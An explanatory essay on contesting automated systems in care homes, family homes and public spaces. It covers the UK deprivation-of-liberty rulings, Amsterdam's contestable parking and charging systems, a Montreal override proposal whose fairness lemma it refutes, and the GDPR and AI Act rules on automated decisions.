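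The *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, which explains a draft reform of this act and a related one on mental health, reports that a 2022 official evaluation found both acts were falling short of their aims. Carers found the procedures too long and complicated, and the paperwork took time away from talking to clients about voluntary alternatives. The government sent the draft out for advice in May 2025, according to the Hoge Raad, the Dutch supreme court. Simpler rules would help if carers spend the time they save with the resident, but with fewer reviews, an outsider would ask less often whether she still needs the bracelet.

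### A contented resident behind a locked door

British courts have had to decide what it means when a resident does not object. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to deprive people of their liberty only for specified reasons and through a lawful procedure, and entitles them to a speedy decision by a court. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered three people with learning disabilities who lacked the legal capacity to decide where to live. One lived with a foster mother she was devoted to and had never tried to leave.

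The majority adopted an "acid test" under which a person who lacks capacity is deprived of her liberty if she is under continuous supervision and control and is not free to leave, whether or not she is happy. Lady Hale wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage". The finding meant that somebody independent had to check whether the arrangement was justified, but it did not imply that anyone had treated her badly. New Law Journal reports that about 400,000 people a year in England and Wales counted as deprived of their liberty under this test.

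On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled the decision. According to the court's summary, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), judges must look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how carers apply them. No single factor is decisive. The purpose of a restriction is relevant, as is whether the person lives somewhere fairly normal, such as their own home. In difficult cases, it helps to ask how closely their situation resembles imprisonment in a cell.

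The court also separated consent from legal capacity. Someone who cannot weigh up a decision about her care may still know where she lives and be able to show whether she is happy there. If so, she can validly consent to an arrangement that would otherwise deprive her of her liberty. In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) add that her consent can be tacit if she understands her situation and does not object when she has a realistic opportunity to do so. The judges described locking a care home's doors to stop vulnerable residents from wandering into the street as a fairly limited restriction.

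There is a good case for this change. The old test gave no weight to the opinion of a woman who says every day that she likes her home. Assessments can be intrusive, and carrying out hundreds of thousands of them is expensive. The 2014 majority had wanted the label "deprivation of liberty" partly because it brought regular reviews. In the new judgment, the court replies that wanting safeguards is not a good reason to stretch the term's meaning, and that people in care have other protections.

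Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports a concern that people who depend on their carers may be too frightened to say what they want. Wells (2026) writes in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the judgment arguably permits a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody may be detained except by the law of the land.

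Berlin's example of a prisoner who becomes free by learning to like prison is also a problem for the court. The court says that a deprivation of liberty requires coercion, and that it is difficult to see how someone who is happy to stay is being coerced. Pettit would reply that a contented resident stays by her own choice only until she changes her mind, and that the staff would then decide whether she could leave. The judges were interpreting a treaty rather than writing a theory of freedom, but Pettit's point explains why the independent check mattered even for people who seemed content.

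Silence is also weak evidence of consent unless objecting is easy, as with the households that never opted out of their utility's schemes. The court partly recognised this when it said that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. Government guidance published two weeks later, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff that compliance does not automatically mean consent. It says they should watch for attempts to leave or push carers away, and consider whether sedatives, fear or a wish not to be a burden might be keeping someone quiet. They should refer doubtful cases to the local authority or the Court of Protection, which decides such matters for people who lack capacity.

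This depends heavily on the people who control the locked door. Under the old test, an outsider routinely examined a quiet resident's case. Now that may happen only if the staff notice that something is wrong, and busy staff have little reason to look for problems when a resident causes no trouble. The Dutch act is more cautious because it requires the procedure for locking in a person who can't decide for herself, even if she never complains.

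Sensors could make a resident's objections to being kept inside harder or easier to see. If an alarm brings a nurse to distract her before she reaches the door, nobody will see her rattle the handle. But the sensor's log may show that she walked to the door fourteen times last night. Staff usually collect such records to keep residents in, but an assessor could use them as evidence that she wants to leave. Someone would still have to ask her why she went to the door, since she may only have been looking for the toilet.

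### Four rules for one front door

Suppose a man of eighty with early dementia lives with his daughter in a house she owns. He likes to go for a walk at five in the morning, and last winter he got lost for two hours. She wants a smart lock to keep the front door shut until seven.

| Rule | What happens to the door | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | It stays locked until seven | He has no say in his own home |
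| The person most affected decides | It opens at five | She has to go and look for him if he gets lost |
| Take the average | It opens at six | He misses his walk and she still worries |
| Safety comes first | It stays locked, unless there is a fire | Almost any risk could justify a lock |

Letting the owner decide always produces an answer, and systems with a single administrator more or less work this way already. But it also favours an abusive partner who bought the thermostat or a landlord who chose the lock. If a daughter owns her father's home, that is a good reason to let her choose the colour of the door, but not a good reason to let her decide when he may go out.

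Giving the decision to the person most affected works well in the tenants' case, since they use the door every day and the owners may not. Here it is less clear who is most affected. The lock restricts his movements, but if the door is unlocked she may lose sleep and her job. If she can no longer cope, he may have to move to a care home, where the door will probably be locked all day.

Averaging people's preferences suits things that come in degrees, such as temperature, when everyone has about as much at stake. It also rewards exaggeration. If one resident wants the door open at five and another wants it open at seven, the first can claim to want three, and the average will be five.

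The father must be able to get out in a fire, so safety has to come first in at least that respect. Otherwise, putting safety first gives little guidance, because a walk at five that is dangerous in January is pleasant in June, and staying indoors also puts an old man's health and spirits at risk.

The law offers limited help inside a family home. The Dutch act would not apply to a lock the daughter installed herself. In the UK, Article 5 applies only where the state bears some responsibility, but Kelly and colleagues note that this can include a private arrangement officials know about. If a social worker has seen the lock, the father may have a right to an independent decision about it.

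One better arrangement would leave the door unlocked from the inside and sound a chime in the daughter's bedroom when he opens it. He could also carry a tracking tag if he agrees to it. He could still take his walk, and she could tell if he had been gone too long. The chime would wake her at five most mornings, so they should try the arrangement for a month and then decide again. Someone from outside the family, such as a dementia nurse, should ask him how it has gone, without his daughter in the room.

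## How can people contest systems that run public places?

Someone who finds her flat too cold can turn up the heating, but she cannot switch off the traffic lights outside the library if she thinks they keep pedestrians waiting too long, and it would be dangerous if she could. The button at the crossing only lets her request a green light under rules the city has set.

Thousands of people share a road junction, and most of them never meet, so they cannot agree on how the traffic lights should work by talking, as a family might. If each of them could change the lights, the last person to press a button would decide for everyone. Individual control is also difficult with cameras, because a system would have to recognise someone to leave them out of its recordings. Opting out could therefore involve more surveillance than the person objected to.

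A pedestrian may not notice that anything is wrong. If she waits 90 seconds at a crossing, she does not know whether everybody waits that long, or whether the lights near the old people's centre are slower than those near the offices. If software that plans rubbish collection overlooks her street, no lorry comes, and she has nothing to stop. She needs a way to find out how the system affects people, and to challenge its rules before someone who can change them.

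### What a contestable system needs

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), from Delft University of Technology, draws on 19 papers to describe AI systems that are open and responsive to human intervention from the first plans to daily use. It identifies five features such a system should have. The examples below apply them to a camera that checks parked cars.

| Feature | What it does | Example |
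|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limit what the system can do on its own | A second program also reads the number plate, and a person checks any disagreement |
| Interactive controls | Let operators, and sometimes the people affected, correct a decision | An inspector rejects a match because the car was waiting at a red light |
| Explanations | Show what happened and why the city thinks it was right | The driver sees the photographs and the parking rule |
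| Intervention requests | Let people, or someone acting for them, ask for a human review | The driver appeals, and an official can cancel the fine |
| Tools for scrutiny | Let outsiders examine the system as a whole | A residents' group compares error rates between districts |

A reviewer who has only the information the software used will probably repeat its mistake, so Alfrink and colleagues want reviewers to have more information, as well as the authority to change the result. They also want the person affected and the people in charge to exchange arguments. An automatic reply can tell a driver how the software reached its result, but a person has to defend the rule it applied.

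The framework also includes six practices for the people who develop and run the system. Before building anything, developers should work out whom the system could harm, what people can contest and who must answer them. They should let affected groups argue about the design itself, including what data to collect. The framework calls this an "agonistic" approach, after a political theory that treats conflict as a normal and useful part of democracy. During development, developers should test the system with those groups and leave time to fix the problems they find. Once the system is running, its operators should monitor it for unfair results and treat complaints as evidence about the whole system. Throughout its life, operators and the public should be taught what the system can and cannot do, and outside bodies such as regulators and campaign groups should be able to supervise it.

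Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that many of the papers they used had not tested their proposals. The framework also requires time for discussion, so it probably doesn't suit cases such as taking over from a self-driving car. For a later study, *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues turned the ideas into an infographic and gave it to 18 practitioners in five workshops. The participants used it to redesign an existing public system, producing ten concept designs. This suggests that designers can work with the framework, but concept designs cannot show whether it helps anyone get a mistake corrected.

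### Amsterdam's parking cameras

Amsterdam's camera cars, described in Alfrink's *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already have several of these features. The cars photograph number plates, and software checks each plate against a national parking register. The driver has five minutes after the scan to pay. If she does not, an employee of the company that runs the system looks at four photographs to check the plate and see whether there was a good reason for stopping, such as unloading. In doubtful cases, the employee sends an inspector on a motor scooter. A driver who is fined can see the photographs on a website, with bystanders blurred, and has six weeks to appeal.

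The city added the human check only after the cars were on the road, when it became clear that some drivers deserved an exemption. It also added the website where people can review the photographs and object. People whose work requires brief stops, such as parcel couriers, had the most to lose from the original version. Consulting couriers before the launch might well have revealed the problem, which is the argument for contesting a design early.

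Alfrink then used the cars to explore what a more contestable system might look like. He and a filmmaker made a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish in the street and directs collection lorries to it. In the video, people avoid a public space because they feel watched, the software mistakes somebody's belongings for rubbish, and rubbish piles up because the software's predictions are outdated. Residents look at an explanation, contact the city and discuss the problem with an official, and the city decides what to change. It removes personal data before the car transmits anything, has a person check the images, and updates the software with new data.

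Between May and September 2022, Alfrink showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed them about the obstacles. They broadly liked the idea but named 13 difficulties. Citizens may not know enough to challenge a system on equal terms. Some believed, for example, that the parking cars recorded people's faces. Officials also have gaps in their knowledge. Contracts with suppliers typically last three years, so if the city realises in the first year that it should have demanded more transparency, it may have to wait until the next contract. One interviewee compared the likely workload to freedom of information requests, on which the staff were two years behind.

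The civil servants also worried about what they called reporting inequality, where residents of affluent districts report more rubbish and so get better service. Suppose two districts each have 100 piles of rubbish, and residents report 40 of them in one and 10 in the other. A city that relies on reports will send four times as many lorries to the first district. A camera car would find 100 piles in each, so the automated system is fairer here. But if residents of the first district file most of the objections to the automated system's priorities, the process for contesting it could bring the inequality back.

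Alfrink used the interviews to build a model of five ways objections can reach the people who make decisions. Citizens can appeal a decision, take part in developing the software, or take part in making the policy behind it. The city can also look for patterns across appeals and pass them to the developers or to the politicians.

It matters who learns about successful appeals. Suppose a city fines 300 parents for stopping outside a nursery, and all of them win their appeals. If nobody counts the appeals, the fines will continue. A developer can fix the problem if the rules allow parents ten minutes and the software fails to apply this, but only politicians can fix it if the rules allow no time at all. Alfrink found that Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and on involving citizens in development, and did much less to pass patterns in the appeals back to developers or politicians.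 One civil servant said that ten people making the same complaint should lead officials to consider whether something was wrong, but that the city was quick to treat such people as a nuisance.

Nobody in this study had received a fine or lived on a street where the imaginary car would drive. The interviews are good evidence about obstacles inside a city government, but they don't show whether residents would use the process or trust its results.

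### A charging station made of cardboard

An earlier project in Amsterdam did ask the public. The city had about 2,500 public charging stations for electric cars, and 452 of them were in a scheme that varied the charging speed, for example by speeding up when more solar power was available. Drivers at these stations could not tell why their cars were charging slowly. According to TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation*, a team from the city, the university and several partners built a prototype of a transparent charging station that would show drivers how it made its decisions.

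Alfrink tested a full-size cardboard replica of the charger with a tablet on top. The tablet listed the rules that affected charging speed, including grid capacity, solar power supply and priority for shared cars. At the end, it showed a receipt with how much electricity the car had received and how the rules had changed during the session. The replica did not actually charge cars, and a researcher moved the screens forward with a hidden remote control. Nine drivers tried it at a fast-charging site in the middle of the Netherlands.

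Most of the drivers didn't mind the automation. Charging in the city is slow anyway, and many liked the idea of using automation for shared goals such as a stable grid. They objected much more to the priority given to shared cars, which none of them drove. One driver linked this priority to the city's left-leaning politics and feared that politicians would go further. He disliked the policy that the software carried out, and a better explanation of the software would not have changed his mind.

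Many drivers found the information a burden because they only wanted to plug in and leave. Several mistook the list of rules for a menu and tried to choose from it. When one learned she could not, she asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" For some drivers, the explanations mainly drew attention to how little say they had, although the designers had expected the explanations to help people judge whether the system was fair.

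Alfrink interprets the results using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". A dissatisfied customer can take her business elsewhere (exit) or complain and try to get things changed (voice). Most drivers said they would look for another charging point, and hardly anyone mentioned trying to influence the people who ran the system. One said he would post about it on Twitter. TU Delft reports that the prototype let users see a record of the charging speed and file a complaint, but none of the nine drivers spontaneously said they would use the record if they disagreed with a decision.

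A sample of nine people at a fast-charging site doesn't show how many drivers in Amsterdam would complain. They also had little at stake, because the slow charge was imaginary and most could charge somewhere else. But going elsewhere is a poor remedy for problems with a public service. If drivers who dislike the priority for shared cars leave without complaining, the city may conclude that the remaining users approve of it. A pedestrian who has to cross a particular road to reach her doctor can't go elsewhere at all.

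### Must there be a decision to reverse?

Researchers disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, sort existing accounts by when people can object: after a decision, before the system is in use, or at any point in its life. They put the Delft framework in the last group. They would widen the concept further to include what people do, such as encouraging employees to voice criticism or rejecting AI altogether, as well as what a system allows.

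Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability much more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. For them, revoking a decision includes reviewing or correcting it. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it does not have to prove that the decision was wrong.

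One criticism of the account by Alfrink and colleagues is that it mixes the question of whether a city is justified in using a system at all with the question of whether it treated one person wrongly. These questions call for different evidence. An expert can check the error rate of a number-plate reader across 100,000 cars, but a driver needs to know what it did with hers, because even a very accurate reader may have misread her plate.

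Huang and Grote also distinguish contesting a decision from "recourse", which means learning how to get a better decision next time. Many computer scientists have tried to serve both purposes with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. For example, a driver might learn from a parking system that buying a permit would have prevented her fine. This helps her avoid another fine but gives her no grounds for disputing the one she has.

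A counterfactual can expose discrimination, but finding the right one may take many attempts. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant who would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have got an interview if she had been a white man. Checking one characteristic at a time would miss this. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

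Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, also limit contestability to reversing decisions. They show that common methods of explaining AI can at most reveal that a system makes errors in cases similar to a person's own, which is weak evidence that it made an error in hers. They recommend three better kinds of evidence, illustrated here with a parking ticket. The system may have used incorrect information, such as a misread plate. It may have ignored something that should have overruled the result, such as the driver unloading a wheelchair. Or several equally good models may give different results for the case, for example if one reads a muddy character as an 8 and another as a B.

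For parking fines, the narrow accounts are more useful because they specify what a driver should receive. Without that, a city could hold workshops, publish documents and call its system contestable even if no driver ever got a fine cancelled. But the narrow accounts leave out much of what happens in public places. When a pedestrian waits too long at a crossing, or someone avoids a square because of its cameras, they have received no decision that anyone could revoke. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that no human takes part in the decision, whereas in Amsterdam an employee checks every fine.

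It seems better to let people challenge rules as well as individual decisions, while still requiring that a challenge be able to change something. A residents' meeting about the crossing would then count if someone had to review the timing of the lights afterwards and could change it, but not if officials only took notes.

### One complaint or many

Challenging a rule usually takes more than one person. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design. The experts sorted cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, then discussed a French system for detecting welfare fraud. Based on the interviews, the paper distinguishes individual contesting, in which people challenge decisions about themselves, from collective contesting, in which they join others to challenge a pattern of decisions or the system itself.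 People can do either through the courts or through other channels, such as mediation or an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints.

Individual challenges rarely change a system because they mostly serve the person who brings them. A driver who gets an €80 parking fine cancelled has little reason to find out how many other fines were wrong. The city may also find it cheaper to cancel the fines of the few people who appeal than to fix the fault. If 1,000 drivers receive incorrect fines and 50 appeal successfully, the city still collects the other 950.

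Alfrink and colleagues recommend letting people get explanations and bring challenges as a group, and publishing individual appeals so that people can find others in the same position. Publishing appeals would need some care, because a record of parking appeals may reveal where people were on a certain day. Group action can reduce inequality in who reports problems, since a tenants' association can speak for people who would never write to the city. But organising takes time and confidence, so districts that send few complaints may also form few associations.

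Groups can succeed in contesting a public system, as they did in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Residents and civil-rights groups objected to the police department's number-plate cameras, partly because they feared that immigration authorities would get the data. The city manager withdrew a proposal to extend the programme, which ended that month. Because the programme was a trial with an expiry date, its opponents only had to stop an extension, which is much easier than persuading a city to remove a permanent system.

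San Diego fitted more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and other sensors, which officials had presented largely as a way to save energy and study traffic. Residents later learned that the police were using the video in investigations. A coalition of community groups campaigned against this, and in September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras off until the city had rules for them. The council passed an ordinance and created a privacy advisory board. In 2023, however, it approved a new network of streetlight cameras with number-plate readers for the police, although the board had recommended against it. The new process required officials to listen to residents, but the council could still overrule their objections.

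### A right to override the city

A proposal from Montreal would give such a board the power to stop a system. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, sets out rules for interrupting the software that runs power grids, public buildings and traffic lights. There are three levels of authority:

| Level | Who can act | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | The engineers on duty | There is an immediate risk to safety or to the system | Up to 4 hours |
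| 2. Municipal pause | A designated city official | Measurements of fairness, accessibility or service pass a limit | Up to 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | The harm is material, persistent or systemic | Up to 30 days |

The time limits are longer for more deliberate decisions. An engineer who smells smoke needs to act before collecting evidence, but has little authority to decide how a city should share out its electricity. The board can put a system on hold for 30 days, and the city must then notify the public and prepare a plan to fix the problem. Mushkani does not say whether the board can renew the hold if the city has fixed nothing by then.

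To decide when a system is unfair, the city would calculate a disparity ratio:

D = (h₁ / b₁) ÷ (h₂ / b₂)

Here h₁ is the average harm to the group the city wants to protect, and b₁ is that group's baseline, such as its demand for electricity. The other two terms are the same quantities for everyone else. If a power shortage leaves the protected group without 12% of the electricity it wanted and everyone else without 10%, the ratio is 1.2. Mushkani suggests 1.2 as the default threshold for an override, but expects each city to set its own after public discussion. Other triggers include 30 minutes in a day without an accessible service, such as a lift, and a predicted safety risk above one in 10,000 per hour.

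An override would switch the system to a fallback state instead of turning it off, since shutting down traffic lights, for example, would make a junction dangerous. On the grid, the fallback rotates power cuts between areas, limits how much worse the protected group can fare, and exempts clinics and lifts. In buildings, it keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24 °C and limits the build-up of carbon dioxide. At junctions, it replaces the adaptive software with a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. It also gives buses priority on certain routes.

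The proposal includes a "deliberative audit", which puts several practices from the Delft framework into a fixed order. Officials and community groups first agree on the protected services, measurements and fallbacks. The software then runs in "shadow mode", making decisions without carrying them out. The groups rehearse emergencies around a table before the city decides whether to switch the system on. Organisations representing older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing advised on the measurements and fallbacks but did not endorse any of the thresholds.

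### A guarantee with a gap

Mushkani also offers a mathematical guarantee, in the form of a lemma, a small result that supports a larger argument. Suppose the fallback makes sure that, at every moment, the protected group loses electricity at no more than 1.2 times the rate of everyone else. The lemma states that the ratio for the whole period will then also be at most 1.2. In symbols, if

h₁(t) / b₁(t) ≤ 1.2 × h₂(t) / b₂(t)

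at every time step t, then

Σh₁ / Σb₁ ≤ 1.2 × Σh₂ / Σb₂

where Σ means the total over all the steps. The proof adds up both sides of the first inequality and divides by the baselines to get the second.

That step is not valid in general, because adding up a series of ratios is not the same as taking the ratio of the totals. A day with two periods is enough to show this:

| | Protected group's demand | Protected group's cut | Others' demand | Others' cut |
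|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 MWh | 0 | 9 MWh | 0 |
| Evening | 9 MWh | 4.5 MWh | 1 MWh | 0.5 MWh |
| Whole day | 10 MWh | 4.5 MWh | 10 MWh | 0.5 MWh |

In the morning, nobody loses power. In the evening, both groups lose half the electricity they want, so the fallback stays within the cap in both periods. But over the whole day, the protected group loses 45% of its electricity and the others lose 5%, a ratio of 9.

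The lemma does hold if the two groups' demands stay in the same proportion. Suppose the protected group always wants a third as much electricity as the others. Then its cut at each step is at most 1.2 × ⅓ of theirs, and so is its total cut. Its total demand is also a third of theirs, so the share of demand it loses is at most 1.2 times the share they lose. In practice, the proportion probably varies, because people who use medical equipment at home or who are in all day are likely to use electricity at different times from people who work in offices.

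In the example, the protected group loses far more over the day, even though the evening cut could be called fair because everyone loses half. The monitoring is supposed to catch this sort of pattern. A fallback could track running totals instead, but that would not always work. Even if the others lost their entire 1 MWh in the evening, a cap on the totals would allow the protected group to lose only 1.2 MWh, leaving 2.8 MWh of the 5 MWh shortage uncovered.

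Even where the lemma is correct, it guarantees little, because it applies only while a fallback that already enforces the cap is running. It doesn't cover the hours before somebody starts that fallback.

### What the simulations found

Mushkani tested the idea on three simulated systems. The power simulation covers a day in 15-minute steps and includes a shortage that forces cuts. Customers fall into two groups, those with medical or accessibility needs and those without. The override does not change the total unserved energy, which is the electricity people wanted but did not get.

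| | Ordinary controller | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Total unserved energy | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Protected customers' share | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| General customers' share | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

The override moved about 35.5 MWh of cuts from protected to general customers, more than doubling the general customers' losses. Judging by the ratios, protected customers accounted for about a quarter of demand. They bore 65% of the cuts under the ordinary controller and 19% with the override. If all customers had lost the same proportion of their demand, the protected ones would have lost about 19 MWh. The override therefore went past equal cuts, and general customers lost a share of their demand about 1.45 times as large as protected customers did.

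That may be right, because an hour without power is more serious for someone who depends on a breathing machine than for someone who misses a television programme. But if the city had named general customers as the group to protect, a ratio of 1.45 would have exceeded the threshold of 1.2 and triggered an override in the opposite direction. The ratio doesn't show who deserves protection, so people have to decide that before calculating it.

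The large improvement also depends on a bad starting point, because the ordinary controller minimised a weighted cost that disadvantaged the protected customers. The figure of 5.61 therefore reflects the weights in the simulation and does not estimate how unfair real power cuts are.

In the heating simulation, older people use a community centre until ten in the evening, but the software lowers the temperature at eight. Staff can eliminate the two hours of discomfort by telling the system that the building is occupied, which takes an extra 77 kWh, or 1.1% of the building's energy use. This correction is sensible, but it still depends on a member of staff noticing that people are cold. A thermostat with a button to keep the heating on until ten would do much the same.

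The traffic simulation has a four-by-four grid of junctions. The override starts if the median wait for pedestrians near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds or buses become too irregular.

| | Adaptive software | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 seconds | 54.6 seconds |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |
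| Mean deviation from planned gap between buses | 1.59 minutes | 0.87 minutes |

The override saves the average pedestrian 48 seconds and delays the average vehicle by six. If there are more than eight vehicles for every pedestrian, vehicles lose more time in total than pedestrians save, though this doesn't count the people on buses. A city might still prefer the override, because a long wait in the rain is worse than a slightly longer one in a car and tempts people to cross on red. The shorter wait is largely expected, because the fallback is designed to limit a pedestrian's red light to 60 seconds.

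The three simulations use only synthetic data, and Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for a real city. The results show that overrides of this kind can work as intended in a model, and roughly who gains and loses from them. They can't show how well the three levels of authority would work in practice, because no resident, official or board took part in a live override.

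### Who can start it?

Despite its name, the Right-to-Override only lets residents file requests. Any resident may file one, but only a city official can order a municipal pause, and only the board can impose a hold, by passing a resolution. This is reasonable, since one angry driver should not be able to change the lights for a whole district. The policy's weakness is that it sets no deadline for answering requests and does not require reasons for refusing them.

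The written policy also differs from the algorithm that Mushkani gives. Under the policy, people decide on the longer interruptions. In the algorithm, the system applies the fallback as soon as a measurement passes its limit, and the review starts afterwards. The automatic version is much better in a three-hour power cut, because a board would not have time to meet. But it means whoever chooses the measurements and thresholds has already made most of the decision.

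Automatic measurements have a great advantage over complaints because they can detect problems that nobody reports. A sensor at a crossing can record how long pedestrians wait in a district where nobody writes to the city, which would reduce the reporting inequality that worried Amsterdam's civil servants. Measurements are much less help to people who object to a system as a whole. If cameras film every street equally, the disparity ratio is 1, even if residents don't want any cameras. The objections in Austin and San Diego were partly to the systems as a whole.

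A city could fix some of this without giving any one person an off switch. It could require the board to vote within a week on any request with, say, 200 signatures, and to publish its reasons. Since well-organised districts would collect signatures more easily, the board should also visit districts that send no requests and ask people there how the system affects them. The city could also give every new sensing system an expiry date, as Austin did, so it shuts down unless the council votes to keep it.

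## What does the law give a person who objects?

The Montreal override board is still only a proposal, so someone who objects to a smart environment has to rely on existing law. Suppose a woman has three complaints. Her electricity company locks her thermostat at 26 °C on a hot afternoon. The face scanner on her building's front door does not recognise her at eleven at night. An adaptive traffic signal makes her wait 90 seconds to cross the road every morning.

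A person's chances of objecting successfully depend heavily on where she lives. European Union law gives people general rights against automated decisions, while in the United States their rights vary by state and by who runs the system.

### Solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them just as significantly. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

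The front door fits Article 22 best. The scanner uses data about her face, no human takes part in the decision, and she can't get home. Under European data protection authorities' 2018 guidance, the test is whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and whether the effect lasts. A scan that works on the second attempt would not qualify, but a door that regularly keeps a tenant out probably would. Even then, she has a right to contest the decision but no override to get in tonight, and the landlord normally has a month to answer her request.

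The thermostat is a weaker case. The company sends the same command to thousands of homes, and if an employee decided to send it, the decision was not solely automated. Four uncomfortable hours probably don't count as a significant effect either, although they might for someone with a heart condition.

Article 22 almost certainly gives her no protection at the crossing. A signal that counts people without identifying them may use no personal data, and it makes no decision about her in particular.

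The article is also harder to apply to continuous adjustment. Suppose heating software reviews a flat every 15 minutes and lowers the target by a tenth of a degree whenever the tenant doesn't react. After thirty reductions, the target is three degrees lower, but no single reduction is significant, and it is unclear which of the 96 daily reviews she should contest. Her lawyer could argue that the whole policy is one decision, but the article's wording fits a single event, such as a refused loan, much better than a gradual drop in temperature.

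The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply if a landlord employs a porter who always follows the scanner's result.

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025, the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. Huang and Grote would call this help with recourse, because it shows the customer how to get accepted next time but not whether the refusal was wrong.

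Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the final law had yet to be negotiated. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies.

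### Contestability by design

A right to human intervention may be hard to use even when it clearly applies. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, points out that people may lack the information they need to exercise it, and that the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. It is also unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that software effectively shapes. Almada concludes that a way to contest decisions must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

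Before buying the scanner for the front door, the landlord would have to ask how often it rejects people with darker skin. The system would keep a record of failed scans, and a named person could open the door at night and adjust how close a match the scanner requires. If the landlord only adds a complaints address after installation, the tenant may discover that nobody kept a record of the failed scans and that only the manufacturer can change the setting.

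Article 25 of the GDPR supports part of this by requiring organisations to build in data protection from the design stage. But Schmude and colleagues note that European laws on explaining and contesting decisions lack guidelines for turning their principles into concrete system requirements. They also note that much current AI cannot update a decision in response to what a person tells it. The scanner may therefore reject the tenant again the day after a porter lets her in.

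### Which buildings and streets are high-risk?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 resembles product safety law, and most of its duties for systems in buildings and streets apply only to those classed as "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain products that need an outside assessment, such as some lifts and gas appliances, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and several uses of biometric data, such as faces and voices.

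Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and the European Commission's *Biometrics* show where the Commission would draw the line:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Traffic analysis that does not itself change anything | No | It has no direct safety function |
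| Anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
| Forecasts of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| A face or fingerprint check at the entrance to a home | No | Residents agreed to register and present themselves |
| Cameras that judge whether a concert crowd is getting aggressive | Yes | They infer people's emotions |

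The traffic signal is therefore high-risk, but the front door is not. The Commission reasons that residents take part knowingly, so the system does not identify them remotely. This is a good reason to worry less about secret surveillance, but it is irrelevant to whether a tenant can get home.

Homes that respond to mood may face stricter rules than homes that lock people out. The European Commission counts a smartwatch that infers emotions from its wearer's voice or heart rate as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results. A home that did the same would probably be high-risk too. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that emotion recognition is generally banned in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

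The line between high-risk and excluded software is least clear for the grid. The Commission treats anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but in another example it excludes anomaly detection when a human operator checks the results. It also excludes software that forecasts grid imbalances, although it acknowledges that a bad forecast could disrupt the electricity supply. A utility whose software chooses which thermostats to lock could argue that the software only manages demand, and a regulator could answer that its purpose is to prevent blackouts.

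The thermostat itself will usually fall outside the definition of a "safety function" in the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, limits the term to functions that prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It excludes systems that only provide convenience, automation or better performance, though a component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property.

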